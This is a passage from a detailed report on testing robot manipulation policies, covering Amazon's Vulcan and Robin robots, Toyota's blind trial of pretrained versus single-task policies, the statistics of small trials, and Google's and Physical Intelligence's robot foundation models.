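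Some failures are also much more serious than others. If the product stays in the gripper, the robot loses less than 20 seconds on average, but if it falls on the floor, somebody has to pick it up. At 224 stows an hour and the failure rates above, one robot would drop about ten products an hour and damage one roughly every hour and a half. Hudson and colleagues say damage has to be very rare for the system to be commercially viable, and that further expansion depends disproportionately on reducing drops and damage.

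The engineers could trace many of these failures to particular parts of the system. The bands were not fully clear in 4.8% of stows, and this caused 19% of the drops. The robot went ahead anyway because 60% of such stows still succeed and most of the cycle's time has already passed. Soft products failed for a different reason. A toy in a plastic bag, for example, slid down the front of the bin because it bent without producing enough force for the sensors to register. Inserting books caused 14% of the damage, for example when pages caught on a neighbouring item and folded back. Crushed lightweight boxes made up another 10%, and a gentler grip would probably prevent most of those. A single network that turned camera images into movements might have dropped the same toy, but the engineers would have had fewer clues about what to fix.

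### Getting the products out again

Amazon uses the name Vulcan for both the stowing robot and a robot that retrieves products from the pods with a camera and a suction cup. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products and can ask a person to take over when it can't move one.

From January to March 2025, 虎嗅网 reports, the picking robots received 6,561 requests that had already passed a check for suitability. They attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, so they succeeded in 90.9% of attempts but completed only 71.5% of requests. Most of the difference comes from the 19.4% of requests that went to people because the software couldn't clear the bands or find a safe way to pick the product. The rate per attempt is useful to an engineer improving the suction cup, but a manager deciding how many people to employ needs the rate per request.

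For each of these handovers, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a station with a person, and the extra trips can cause congestion. Vulcan's developers want to screen out unsuitable requests earlier, which would save trips. It would also raise the 71.5% figure without making the arm any better at picking.

These figures come from an early deployment. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* reported in May 2025 that Vulcan had finished its pilot and was ready for beta testing, and Amazon now expects to expand its use in 2027. Amazon stops using some of its robots before they reach that stage. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system with several arms, but four months later Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations. TechRadar's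 *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* adds that Blue Jay was a prototype, which Amazon had not made clear at the launch.

### Plus One's comparison

Amazon's tests mostly compare a learned model with hand-written rules. For Robin, the learned ranking of picks raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, with about 1.16 million picks in each group. This is strong evidence that learning helps, but it doesn't show whether a narrow policy would outperform a robot foundation model.

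Plus One Robotics, which makes parcel-handling systems, investigated this on a small scale in *Generalist vs Specialist*. In its simulated task, two parcels appear and the robot has to move one of them to a fixed spot. The company collected over 40,000 demonstrations but could use only about 13,000, because the cameras' initial position had made the task visually ambiguous.

Of three policies trained from scratch, ACT was the most successful, with precise picks and fast computation. VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned vocabulary of movements, performed consistently with only one camera view, while ACT had three. Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into a path, was slower and less reliable.

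The fourth model was SmolVLA, a small VLA. When Plus One trained it from scratch, the arm rarely left its starting position. When the company fine-tuned the pretrained version, the arm moved towards the right area and sometimes lined up with a parcel, but it never completed a pick.

This is weak evidence against pretrained models in general. The account gives no success rates or number of trials, so the size of ACT's lead is unknown. It is also the company's own description of an intern's summer 2025 project, which was done entirely in simulation. The model's complete failure after 13,000 usable demonstrations may be due to the fine-tuning as much as to the model itself. At the Siemens factory, engineers fine-tuned the larger π0.5 for a real packing station with 2,535 episodes. Plus One planned to test π0 and three other larger models next, then retrain the most promising ones on data from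 working warehouses. Toyota's blind trial, covered in the next section, was a controlled comparison on physical robots.

The result supports the narrower conclusion that, for one repetitive task with plenty of demonstrations, training from scratch can work well and pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will even learn the task.

### Why a fixed site is easier to test

Before an operator takes over a robot, the operator and supplier usually agree on an acceptance test. It might require the robot to pick the site's own parcels with a 98% success rate over five days, without exceeding a set number of stoppages. Such a test is far more informative for a robot that works at one fixed site than for one that has to work anywhere.

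The operator already knows much of what the robot will encounter. The cameras and lights stay in place, and the inventory system lists the products in each bin. The operator can therefore test the robot on the current mix of products, though the warehouse may later stock others.

Failures are also easy to record. Amazon's item tracking automatically logged the stows that dropped a product or left it in the gripper, and people then checked the labels. A stowing robot that makes about 260 attempts an hour for 20 hours produces 5,200 results a day. That is enough to estimate a 4.8% failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence and assuming independent attempts. A laboratory that runs 50 trials and sees 90% succeed has a margin of error of about eight points. Rarer events take longer to measure. The robot would damage only about 13 products a day, too few to tell whether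 a change had reduced the damage by a quarter.

With this many attempts, an operator can compare two versions fairly by assigning work to them at random, but it still has to measure the right things. In the Robin test by Li and colleagues, the version that missed fewer picks also picked up several parcels at once slightly more often, 0.89% of the time against 0.84%. Per million picks, that version would make about 4,300 fewer misses and 500 more multiple picks. The trade is probably worth making, but an operator who counted only misses wouldn't have known about the extra multiple picks.

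Finally, a warehouse can use a picking robot that completes only 71.5% of its requests because people can finish the rest. A robot working alone in a home would have to do much better. Human help can also make the robot's results look better than they are, so the acceptance test should state whether a request that the robot passes to a person counts as a failure.

The result applies to the site where the test took place. Plus One Robotics notes that lighting, glare and camera angles vary between warehouses, so the next site needs at least some testing of its own. The section on competition between suppliers covers what that adds to the cost per site.

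### What changes after acceptance

Even at one site, the test result gradually becomes out of date. Jayaraj calls the mismatch between the robot that passed the test and the robot now at work "site drift". His account draws on engineering experience rather than a study, but the causes he lists are ordinary: cameras shift, grippers become looser or stiffer, the customer moves a fixture, and dirt builds up over weeks of shifts.

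Small changes in the hardware can cause picking errors. If a camera 1.5 metres above a conveyor tilts by half a degree, its estimate of a parcel's position moves by about 13 millimetres, which could put a suction cup over the parcel's edge. The error from a worn cup is harder to see. Robin's model treats more active cups as a sign of a more stable pick, but a cracked cup would still count as active, so the model would overestimate the pick's stability.

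The effect of changes in the goods is easier to measure. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ordinary Amazon picks, then tested it on picks of products that were often partly buried. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random successful pick above a random failed one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The model scored 90.6% on ordinary picks and 85.9% on the new ones. Further training on about 8,500 of the new picks raised the second score to 88.1%. The remaining gap may exist simply because buried products are harder to judge.

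Improvements to the robot can cause drift too. Hudson and colleagues found that the model they trained to predict success needs a continual supply of new data, because the old data predate the latest changes to the robot. The basic software also nearly always puts the largest possible product in the smallest possible gap, so the old data contain few examples of anything else. To collect other examples, the robot deliberately tried something riskier in up to 5% of attempts.

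A drop in performance is fairly easy to notice in a busy warehouse. If Robin's missed picks rose from the newer version's 1.80% back to the older version's 2.23%, about 8,000 picks would usually be enough to show it. Finding the cause is harder. Jayaraj says technicians often begin by comparing the last good cycle with the failed one, looking for a change in the arm's pose, the motor current or the position of a fixture. The model may still be producing exactly the same output as in the acceptance test.

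Amazon's divided design offers another check. Each time the stowing robot pushes items aside, it measures the actual space, which can be compared with the prediction from the camera images. Predictions based on images alone were about 36 millimetres too small on average. If that error suddenly changed at one workstation, an engineer would have good reason to inspect the cameras there before retraining any model.

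### Moving towards pretrained models

Amazon has started to use foundation models for picking in Sparrow, its robot that handles individual products, though this doesn't mean that a general policy controls its arms. Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon's robotics business, said in an October 2026 interview summarised by 虎嗅网 that products are so varied that engineers can't keep writing separate rules for each new kind of item. The summary includes no measured improvement.

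Wang and colleagues do give one, for a model that estimates whether a suction pick will succeed. They wanted to replace measurements that experts designed by hand, such as those in Robin's model, with features that a network learns from images. Pretraining on public photographs wasn't enough. The network also needed pretraining on Amazon's own images, during which it learned to fill in hidden parts of a scene.

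| Pretraining of the image network | Score on ordinary picks |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| Public photographs | 84.4% |
| Public photographs, then 3,400 Amazon images | 87.9% |
| Public photographs, then 343,000 Amazon images | 90.6% |

The small model with hand-designed measurements scored about four points below the best network but above the version pretrained only on public photographs. For parcels, which vary less than products, the best network's advantage was only 1.8 points. These scores measure how well a model ranks recorded picks, so a gain of four points doesn't mean four more successful picks in every hundred. The network also lacks the short list of measurements that lets an engineer see why a pick failed.

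The resulting model is pretrained and in-house, but still narrow because it only judges suction picks. Like Robin's model, it depends on Amazon's log of past picks. A new entrant could download the same public starting point, but without such a log it would have only the version that performed worse than the hand-designed measurements.

Some of Amazon's expertise comes from Covariant, a developer of robot foundation models. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* compares their agreement to other deals in which a large technology company gained a start-up's staff and technology without formally buying it.

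Other pretrained models in the company's warehouses handle tasks other than controlling the arms. *Visual Foresight for Robotic Stow* (2026) presents a model that predicts how a bin will look after a planned stow. In tests on records of successful stows, it located the new product much more accurately than simple rules did, but it did not control a robot. The system in *Eluna* (2026) uses a language model to diagnose faults on robotic conveyors, following a written procedure with 63 steps. It produced 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets from about 8,000 triggers. Early feedback suggested that staff resolved problems much faster. A wrong diagnosis would waste a technician's time but would not move an arm.

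## Toyota's blind trial of single-task and pretrained policies

Plus One's simulated test was too small to show whether a robot does one job better when its policy has first learned hundreds of others. Toyota Research Institute, a subsidiary of the carmaker, ran a much larger test. Its July 2025 preprint, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), compares single-task and pretrained policies in 1,800 runs on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The study later appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*, and a data deposit from April 2026, *Data from* (2026), gives the outcomes of individual runs.

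### The policies and their training

Toyota calls its pretrained model a large behavior model. The model takes images from up to six cameras, the positions of two grippers and a written instruction, and outputs 1.6 seconds of movement. The arms carry out the first 0.8 seconds, then the model calculates the next movement from fresh images. The model is a VLA in the broad sense, although Barreiros and colleagues use that name for models with a larger language component.

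The pretraining data came to about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Toyota collected 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, mostly by having people steer the arms remotely. The rest came from public collections. But training drew more heavily on Toyota's own data, which supplied about three quarters of the examples the model learned from.

For each test task, the researchers trained a single-task policy on demonstrations of that task alone. They made a fine-tuned specialist by training the pretrained model further on demonstrations of the same task. If the task was already in the pretraining data, they also tested the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

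All the policies had the same network design, including an image network already trained on captioned pictures, so the comparison isolates the effect of pretraining on robot data. The single-task policies for physical robots had 100,000 training steps on their task, against 30,000 for the fine-tuned specialists, so too little training is unlikely to explain their results. Because Toyota trained everything in-house, the trial compares narrow training with broad training and doesn't show whether a company should build a model or buy one.

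### How the blind trial worked

An operator who expects the new model to win may give it a slightly easier starting position or a few more seconds to recover from a mistake. Toyota's procedure made this difficult. The operator, who didn't know which policy was running, set up one starting arrangement, ran every policy on it in random order, and reset the scene between runs by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. This also spread slow changes, such as fading daylight, evenly across the policies.

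Each combination of task, policy and condition had 50 runs on a physical robot or about 200 in simulation. The 1,800 physical runs therefore cover only 36 combinations.

Three of the physical tasks were short and had appeared in the pretraining data: putting a kiwi in the middle of the table, turning a mug upright and pushing a coaster to a mug. The other five were much longer and new to the model: clearing a kitchen counter, cleaning a cat's litter box, setting a breakfast tray, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple. The apple task has 14 scored steps, and a run counts as a success only if the robot completes them all. For the long tasks, the researchers therefore also recorded the share of steps completed.

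Toyota also tested some tasks under distribution shift. In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, background, textures and camera positions. On the physical robots, they used unfamiliar objects with added clutter, or moved the task to another robot station where the cameras and arms were arranged differently.

### Results by condition

The table shows the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned specialist had a higher success rate than the single-task policy and the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level.

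| Tasks | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, physical | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, physical | 2 of 5 | Not reported |

In simulation, pretraining made a clear difference on only a few familiar tasks under the original conditions. When the conditions changed, success fell on most tasks, but the fine-tuned specialists' overall lead over the single-task policies widened. Pretraining is therefore more useful to a company whose lighting or goods vary than to one that can keep a station constant.

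Under distribution shift, the count for the long simulated tasks is low partly because both policies rarely finished them. The fine-tuned specialist completed clearly more of the steps in four of those five tasks, and it also got clearly further in four of the five long physical tasks. The single-task policy never finished the breakfast tray task in 50 attempts, while the fine-tuned specialist sometimes did.

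Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model's combined results in simulation were statistically indistinguishable from those of the single-task policies. On physical robots it did worse overall, both under normal conditions and at unfamiliar stations. It was clearly worse in three of the eight individual physical comparisons and clearly better in none. With the kiwi, for example, it succeeded in 20% of runs, compared with 44% for the single-task policy and 82% for the fine-tuned specialist.

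A common failure was doing the wrong task, such as moving an object other than the one in the instruction. Barreiros and colleagues partly blame the model's small language component, and report promising early signs from larger VLAs. This model's results support pretraining as a starting point for a narrow policy, but give little support for installing a general model and relying on instructions alone.

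### How much data pretraining saves

Collecting demonstrations takes people's time. To measure how much of it pretraining saves, the researchers trained policies on part of the data for a task. On the breakfast tray task, the pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations, or about 34, completed more of the steps than the single-task policy trained on all of them.

Barreiros and colleagues estimated that, across the five long simulated tasks, fine-tuning needs less than 30% of the data to match training from scratch. Overall, they report that it needs three to five times less data in settings with varied conditions. These figures exclude the 1,700 hours of data used for pretraining, so a company building its own pretrained model would need to fine-tune it for many tasks before it saved data overall.

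The researchers also pretrained models on a quarter, half and all of Toyota's tasks, and compared them with the full model, which also used the public data. When the models were fine-tuned on 15% of the task demonstrations, each increase in pretraining improved the average share of steps completed. The researchers suggest that less pretraining may be enough for tasks with plenty of demonstrations.

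### The cup task

In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the single-task policy succeeded in 68.5% of runs and the fine-tuned specialist in 33.5%. In 89 of the specialist's 200 runs, the arms didn't leave their starting position before time ran out. Even in the 111 runs where the arms moved, it succeeded only 67 times, or about 60%.

The task had 490 demonstrations, as many as any simulated task in the trial, so a shortage of them wasn't the problem. The likely cause was that some recordings began with the robot standing still, either because the operator was slow to start or because the control software was still loading. These still periods made up 11.7% of Toyota's simulated data and 3.3% of its physical robot data. A policy that imitates the recordings can learn to stand still too, and because the next camera image then looks almost the same as the last, it can keep standing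 still.

For simulated tasks, Toyota had already removed the still periods from the fine-tuning and single-task training data, but not from the pretraining data. When the researchers removed them there too, the fine-tuned specialists started moving promptly and did much better on the affected tasks. But the pretrained model, without fine-tuning, did the wrong task more often. They think this happened because the scene at the start of a recording could fit several tasks, so the model learned to pay attention to the written instruction from those early images, and it learned this less well without them.

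The researchers never saw this freezing on the physical robots. It also didn't appear in the cup task under distribution shift, so an engineer who tested only with altered lighting and textures would have missed it.

### An error that the trial didn't reveal

After finishing the evaluations, the researchers discovered a mistake in the pretraining code. Robots from different data sources move over different ranges, so the software rescales each measurement before training. If $x^{0.02}$ and $x^{0.98}$ are the values below which 2% and 98% of a measurement's values fall, the software converts a value $x$ to

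$$y = 2\,\frac{x-x^{0.02}}{x^{0.98}-x^{0.02}} - 1$$

and cuts off anything outside −1.5 to 1.5. Because of the mistake, some samples used the range of a different source.

Suppose one robot's movements range from −10 to 10 centimetres and another's from −20 to 20. A 5-centimetre movement by the first robot should be scaled to 0.5. If it is scaled with the second robot's range, it becomes 0.25, which converts back to only 2.5 centimetres on the first robot. A model trained on data with such errors learns movements of the wrong size.

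Repeating the physical trials would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a corrected pretrained model and ran it on the 16 familiar simulated tasks. Under normal conditions it performed about the same as the uncorrected model. Under distribution shift it was better overall, and clearly better on four tasks. The published results therefore probably understate what the pretrained model could do when conditions change.

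*Data from* reports a check of only the pretrained model, so the effect on the fine-tuned specialists is unknown. Fine-tuning may have corrected much of the damage. The 1,800 careful physical trials didn't expose the fault because the robots still worked well enough to give plausible results.

### Why an average gain does not protect one task

If fine-tuning raises the success rate of 15 tasks by five points each and lowers that of the sixteenth, turning cups over, by 35, the average still goes up by 2.5 points. A company that does all 16 tasks equally often would benefit, but one that only turns cups over would fail roughly twice as often.

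It may also be hard to predict which task will suffer. In simulation, the fine-tuned specialist did clearly worse on only one task under normal conditions, the cup task, and on only one under distribution shift, stacking plates. The researchers found no single kind of failure that explained the plate-stacking result.

The plate result could be a coincidence. Toyota adjusted its statistical test to account for comparing several policies on one task, but not for examining many tasks. If the two policies were equally good at all 16 tasks, the chance of finding at least one false difference between them could be as high as about 24%. The gap on the cup task is far too large to be a coincidence of this kind.

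Training adds another uncertainty. It involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce policies with different strengths. The statistical tests account for variation between trials but not between training runs, which would have been very expensive to measure. A second run might therefore have produced a better cup policy, or a bad policy for some other task. With either approach, a company needs to test the exact version it plans to install, on the job the robot will do.

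### What 50 trials can show

Barreiros and colleagues calculate that after 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. If a robot succeeds in 25 of 50 runs, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 64%. They warn that many robotics papers may be reporting statistical noise.

Comparing two policies is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. In the physical mug task, the fine-tuned specialist succeeded in 44 of 50 runs (88%) and the single-task policy in 42 (84%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the researchers would need about 1,200 runs of each policy. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 390 runs of each, so even the simulated tests, with 200, may have shown "no clear difference" between some policies that do differ.

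A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, we need enough runs that a robot with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

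For $n = 50$, this gives a failure rate of about 6%, so a robot that has completed 50 runs without a mistake could still fail about once in every 17 attempts. The next table gives the number of failure-free runs needed to rule out other rates, and what each rate would mean for a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Errors a day at that rate |
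|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

At 99% reliability, 10,000 attempts a day would produce 100 errors. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. The apple task can take three minutes, so 3,000 runs could take 150 hours of robot time, plus time to reset the table, and would require 3,000 apples. The results apply only to the policy tested, so strictly the count has to start again if an engineer retrains it.

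Toyota deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between policies are easier to see at that rate than when the policies nearly always succeed. The results are useful for comparing methods, but Toyota didn't intend them to show high reliability, and they don't predict how often a robot would fail at a real job.

The rates also depend on how long the operator is willing to wait. On the physical robots, an operator ended a run when the robot succeeded, did something dangerous or got stuck. In simulation, a fixed time limit applied. The researchers recalculated the physical results for two tasks with the simulation's limit:

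| Physical task and stopping rule | Single-task | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, operator decides | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Kiwi, fixed limit | 20% | 4% | 70% |
| Mug, operator decides | 84% | 56% | 88% |
| Mug, fixed limit | 46% | 28% | 50% |

So the same mug policy can be described as 88% or 50% successful. The lower figure would be more relevant on a production line with a fixed cycle time.

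People also make scoring mistakes. A second group of reviewers checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original record of success in 2.3% of cases. That hardly matters when policies succeed half the time, but if a robot's true failure rate were 1%, scoring errors would outnumber failures. A success rate also doesn't distinguish between a robot that failed by standing still and one that failed by swinging a knife towards someone.

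### Choosing what to test

A warehouse can test a picking robot on its daily work, but a general policy has no such natural test. Someone has to decide which tasks, objects, rooms and instructions to test it on, and how much weight to give each.

The weights can change which policy scores higher. Suppose policy A succeeds with 95% of boxes and 40% of soft bags, while policy B succeeds with 85% of boxes and 70% of bags. If one item in ten is a bag, A succeeds 89.5% of the time and B 83.5%. If half the items are bags, A drops to 67.5% and B to 77.5%. These results are useful to a buyer mainly when the mix of items resembles the buyer's own.

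Toyota had to make this choice for its distribution shifts. The researchers informally tried many changes on earlier models, picked ones that were easy to set up, and avoided those that would make most runs fail. This makes sense for comparing two policies, because it's hard to tell which is better from a test that both fail. But the results under distribution shift therefore don't cover the worst conditions the robots might meet.

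The number of possible conditions grows quickly as factors are added. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied only the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height (three options) and the camera view (three options). That gives up to $121 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}089$ combinations for one task. Adding five lighting levels would raise the total to 5,445, and also adding ten wordings of the instruction would raise it to 54,450. According to the paper, researchers usually run fewer than 15 evaluations per task.

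The researchers wanted to learn more from a small number of runs. Their software starts with a few random tests and fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score for every other combination and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the test that should reduce the uncertainty most, adds the result and repeats. To check the method, they did 2,331 physical runs across three tasks. With a limit of 100 runs, the method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than random testing.

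That is a useful saving, and the predictions can also show where a policy needs more demonstrations. However, one of the main statistical models assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores. This is often reasonable for a cup moved by a few centimetres, but the model could miss a rare failure at one spot. The method also can't reveal problems caused by a condition that nobody thought to include, such as a reflective tabletop.

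### Where single-task policies still win

Zhang and colleagues' November 2025 benchmark offers a comparison with models from outside suppliers. They tested ACT, trained from scratch on one task at a time, against three pretrained VLAs on a two-armed robot. The VLAs were π0, the predecessor of the model at the Siemens factory; a version of OpenVLA with faster control; and RDT-1B, a model with one billion parameters for two-armed robots. The robot had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. Zhang and colleagues report these average success rates:

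| Condition | ACT | π0 | OpenVLA | RDT-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 48.3% | 72.3% | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| Same objects, new positions | 17.8% | 66.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| New objects and positions | 5.5% | 58.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% |

Like Toyota's specialists, π0 was fine-tuned on each task separately. When the objects changed, π0 kept most of its success rate, while ACT lost nearly all of its own. Under training conditions, most of π0's lead came from the two difficult tasks. It unzipped the bag in 67% of runs, against 22% for ACT, and folded the shorts in 52%, while ACT never did. With 100 folding demonstrations instead of 200, π0 never folded them either.

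ACT and π0 had nearly equal success rates on the easier tasks. With the sponge, ACT succeeded 85% of the time and π0 83%. With the dish, π0 succeeded 87% of the time and ACT 86%. When ACT succeeded, it was faster than π0, taking 16 seconds rather than 21 with the sponge and 13 rather than 15 with the dish. ACT took about two hours to train, compared with 24 for π0.

These small differences aren't reliable. Zhang and colleagues say they ran 50 trials for each task, model and condition, so every success rate should be an even percentage. Many are odd, including 85%, 83% and 67%, so they can't be simple counts from 50 trials. Still, a fall from 48.3% to 5.5% is hard to explain by rounding or a few miscounted runs. ACT may also have had too little training, since its listed schedule is 3,000 steps, against 30,000 for π0, and that could account for part of π0's lead.

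ACT beat the other two VLAs by a wide margin under training conditions, so pretraining alone did not make a model competitive. Those two VLAs often moved the gripper close to the sponge but missed it by less than a centimetre. However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on all the tasks together rather than on each one separately, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The case for a single-task policy is therefore strongest when the job is short, the objects are familiar and in fixed positions, and there are enough demonstrations. On such a job it can match a good pretrained model fine-tuned for the same task, can sometimes work faster, and costs less to train. Toyota's cup task shows that it can occasionally do much better, even when the company already has a pretrained model. Training both and comparing them on the actual job would cost little compared with a robot station.

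Pretraining has an advantage in jobs that change frequently, but only to the extent that the training data cover those changes. In a follow-up study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues, including several Toyota researchers, write that gaps in the available robot data still limit how well large behavior models generalise. They investigate adding other kinds of data to training because collecting more demonstrations on robots is expensive.

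## Gemini Robotics 2 and π0.5: models supplied to robot makers

Toyota could run its trial because it had already built a pretrained model. Most robot makers can't build one, but they can get one from a supplier. Physical Intelligence has published a detailed account of how its π0.5 model works, and Google DeepMind released a family of three models, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. A robot maker that uses one of these models avoids the cost of pretraining, but it relies on the supplier's own reliability figures, and sometimes the supplier decides how long the model stays available.

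### From camera image to joint command

A VLA such as π0.5 starts as a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the web. That model can connect the word "plate" with a picture of a plate, but it can't move anything. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in *π0.5* how they added movement.

While the robot runs, software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also converts the words of the instruction and the robot's measurements, such as its joint angles, into tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes all the tokens together, so the word "plate" can influence how it processes the patches that show a plate.

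The model first writes the next subtask as text. If the instruction is "put away the dishes", the subtask might be "pick up the plate". The model then generates a movement for that subtask. With $o$ for the images and measurements, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat\ell$ for the subtask and $a$ for the movement, the two steps are

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

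The rightmost factor gives the probability of the subtask, and the other gives the probability of the movement. The movement factor doesn't contain $\ell$, so once the model has written "pick up the plate", the movement depends on that text and the images, not directly on the user's original words.

A smaller set of parameters, the "action expert", generates the movement by a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and shifts them, over several steps, into a usable movement. In the usual form of the method, training takes a recorded movement $a$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$, mixes them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to output the direction from the noise to the movement:

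$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{target} = a - \varepsilon.$$

For example, if a joint's recorded angle is 30 degrees and the noise is −10, the halfway mix is 10 and the target is +40. When the robot is running, there is no recording, so the network starts from fresh noise and relies on its own predictions. If it started at −10 and took ten steps of +4, it would reach 30.

Flow matching is more complicated than predicting one angle directly, but it handles tasks that have several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average would drive the gripper straight into the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left path and others to the right.

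The result is a chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot's motion controller turns into motor commands. Chunks make the motion smoother and leave time for computation, but the policy can't react to anything new until it processes the next image. Toyota's policies carried out 0.8 seconds of movement at a time, long enough for an arm moving at half a metre a second to travel 40 centimetres.

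Black and colleagues trained π0.5 in two stages. The first used a broad mixture of data and coded movements as discrete tokens, much like words. Only 2.4% of the examples came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest included data from other robots and captioned pictures from the web. The second stage added the action expert and concentrated on household work, including recordings in which people talked a robot through a job step by step. The household data totalled only about 400 hours, but the finished model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Black and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

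Using a model on a robot with different joints, cameras or grippers usually requires fine-tuning it on demonstrations from that robot, because the same output numbers would produce a different movement. Siemens fine-tuned π0.5 for its packing station, and Apple's researchers used the model as a baseline in the trials covered in the next section.

### Google's three models

π0.5 chooses the subtask and the movement with one model. Google divides the work, as Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains. The action model, Gemini Robotics 2, is a VLA that can control two-armed robots and whole humanoids. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), plans the job and outputs text. The third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without a network connection.

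Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how a developer registers an action model as a tool that ER 2 can call. ER 2 sends the action model a step and uses the video feed to determine whether the step is complete. The action model doesn't have to come from Google, and in some tests a person steered the robot remotely in place of an action model.

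ER 2 has to track a step's progress to judge whether the step is complete. When Google asked it to sort video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It also had to identify the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

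Any developer can use a preview version of ER 2 through Google's online service. The two action models are available only to selected testers, who number more than 100 according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

### Adapting to a new robot with 200 examples

Parada writes that Google's On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, "typically with less than 200 examples". Siemens used far more, 2,535 episodes, but it was preparing a robot for work in a factory.

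Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's official fact sheet, reports that success on an adapted Dexmate robot rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the time spent per task increased. On an adapted SO101, a low-cost arm, it rose from 6.7% to 53.3%. The previous version reached only 33.3% and 6.7%, respectively. Even with the most time per task, the Dexmate still failed about one attempt in four and the SO101 nearly one in two.

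Google gives no trial counts with these results. All the percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 45, so each may come from 45 trials. If so, the Dexmate's true success rate could plausibly be from 61% to 86%. The results also depend on time per task, which suggests that a robot with ten jobs would need more data than one with a single job.

The claim doesn't extend to humanoids either. Google DeepMind says it tested On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed robots, and lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses. A robot maker could reasonably expect a working prototype within days, but would still have to do most of the work to make the robot reliable.

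### Reliability figures from the developers

The figures for the larger action model vary widely between tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects them from Google's charts. The last row is for GEN-1, a robot foundation model from the Californian start-up Generalist, and comes from The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). Google and Generalist each measured their own model.

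| Model and robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
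| Gemini Robotics 2, two arms with grippers | Pick and place | 74.2% |
| GEN-1, fine-tuned | Average over several tasks | 99% |

Parada's announcement says that the model can seal a ziplock bag, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts. Screwing in a light bulb requires lining up the thread first, which unscrewing one does not, so a buyer who saw only the unscrewing demonstration would misjudge how well the model screws one in. The SharpaWave results are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 trials per task. With so few trials, even the 92% result could reflect a true success rate as low as about 75%.

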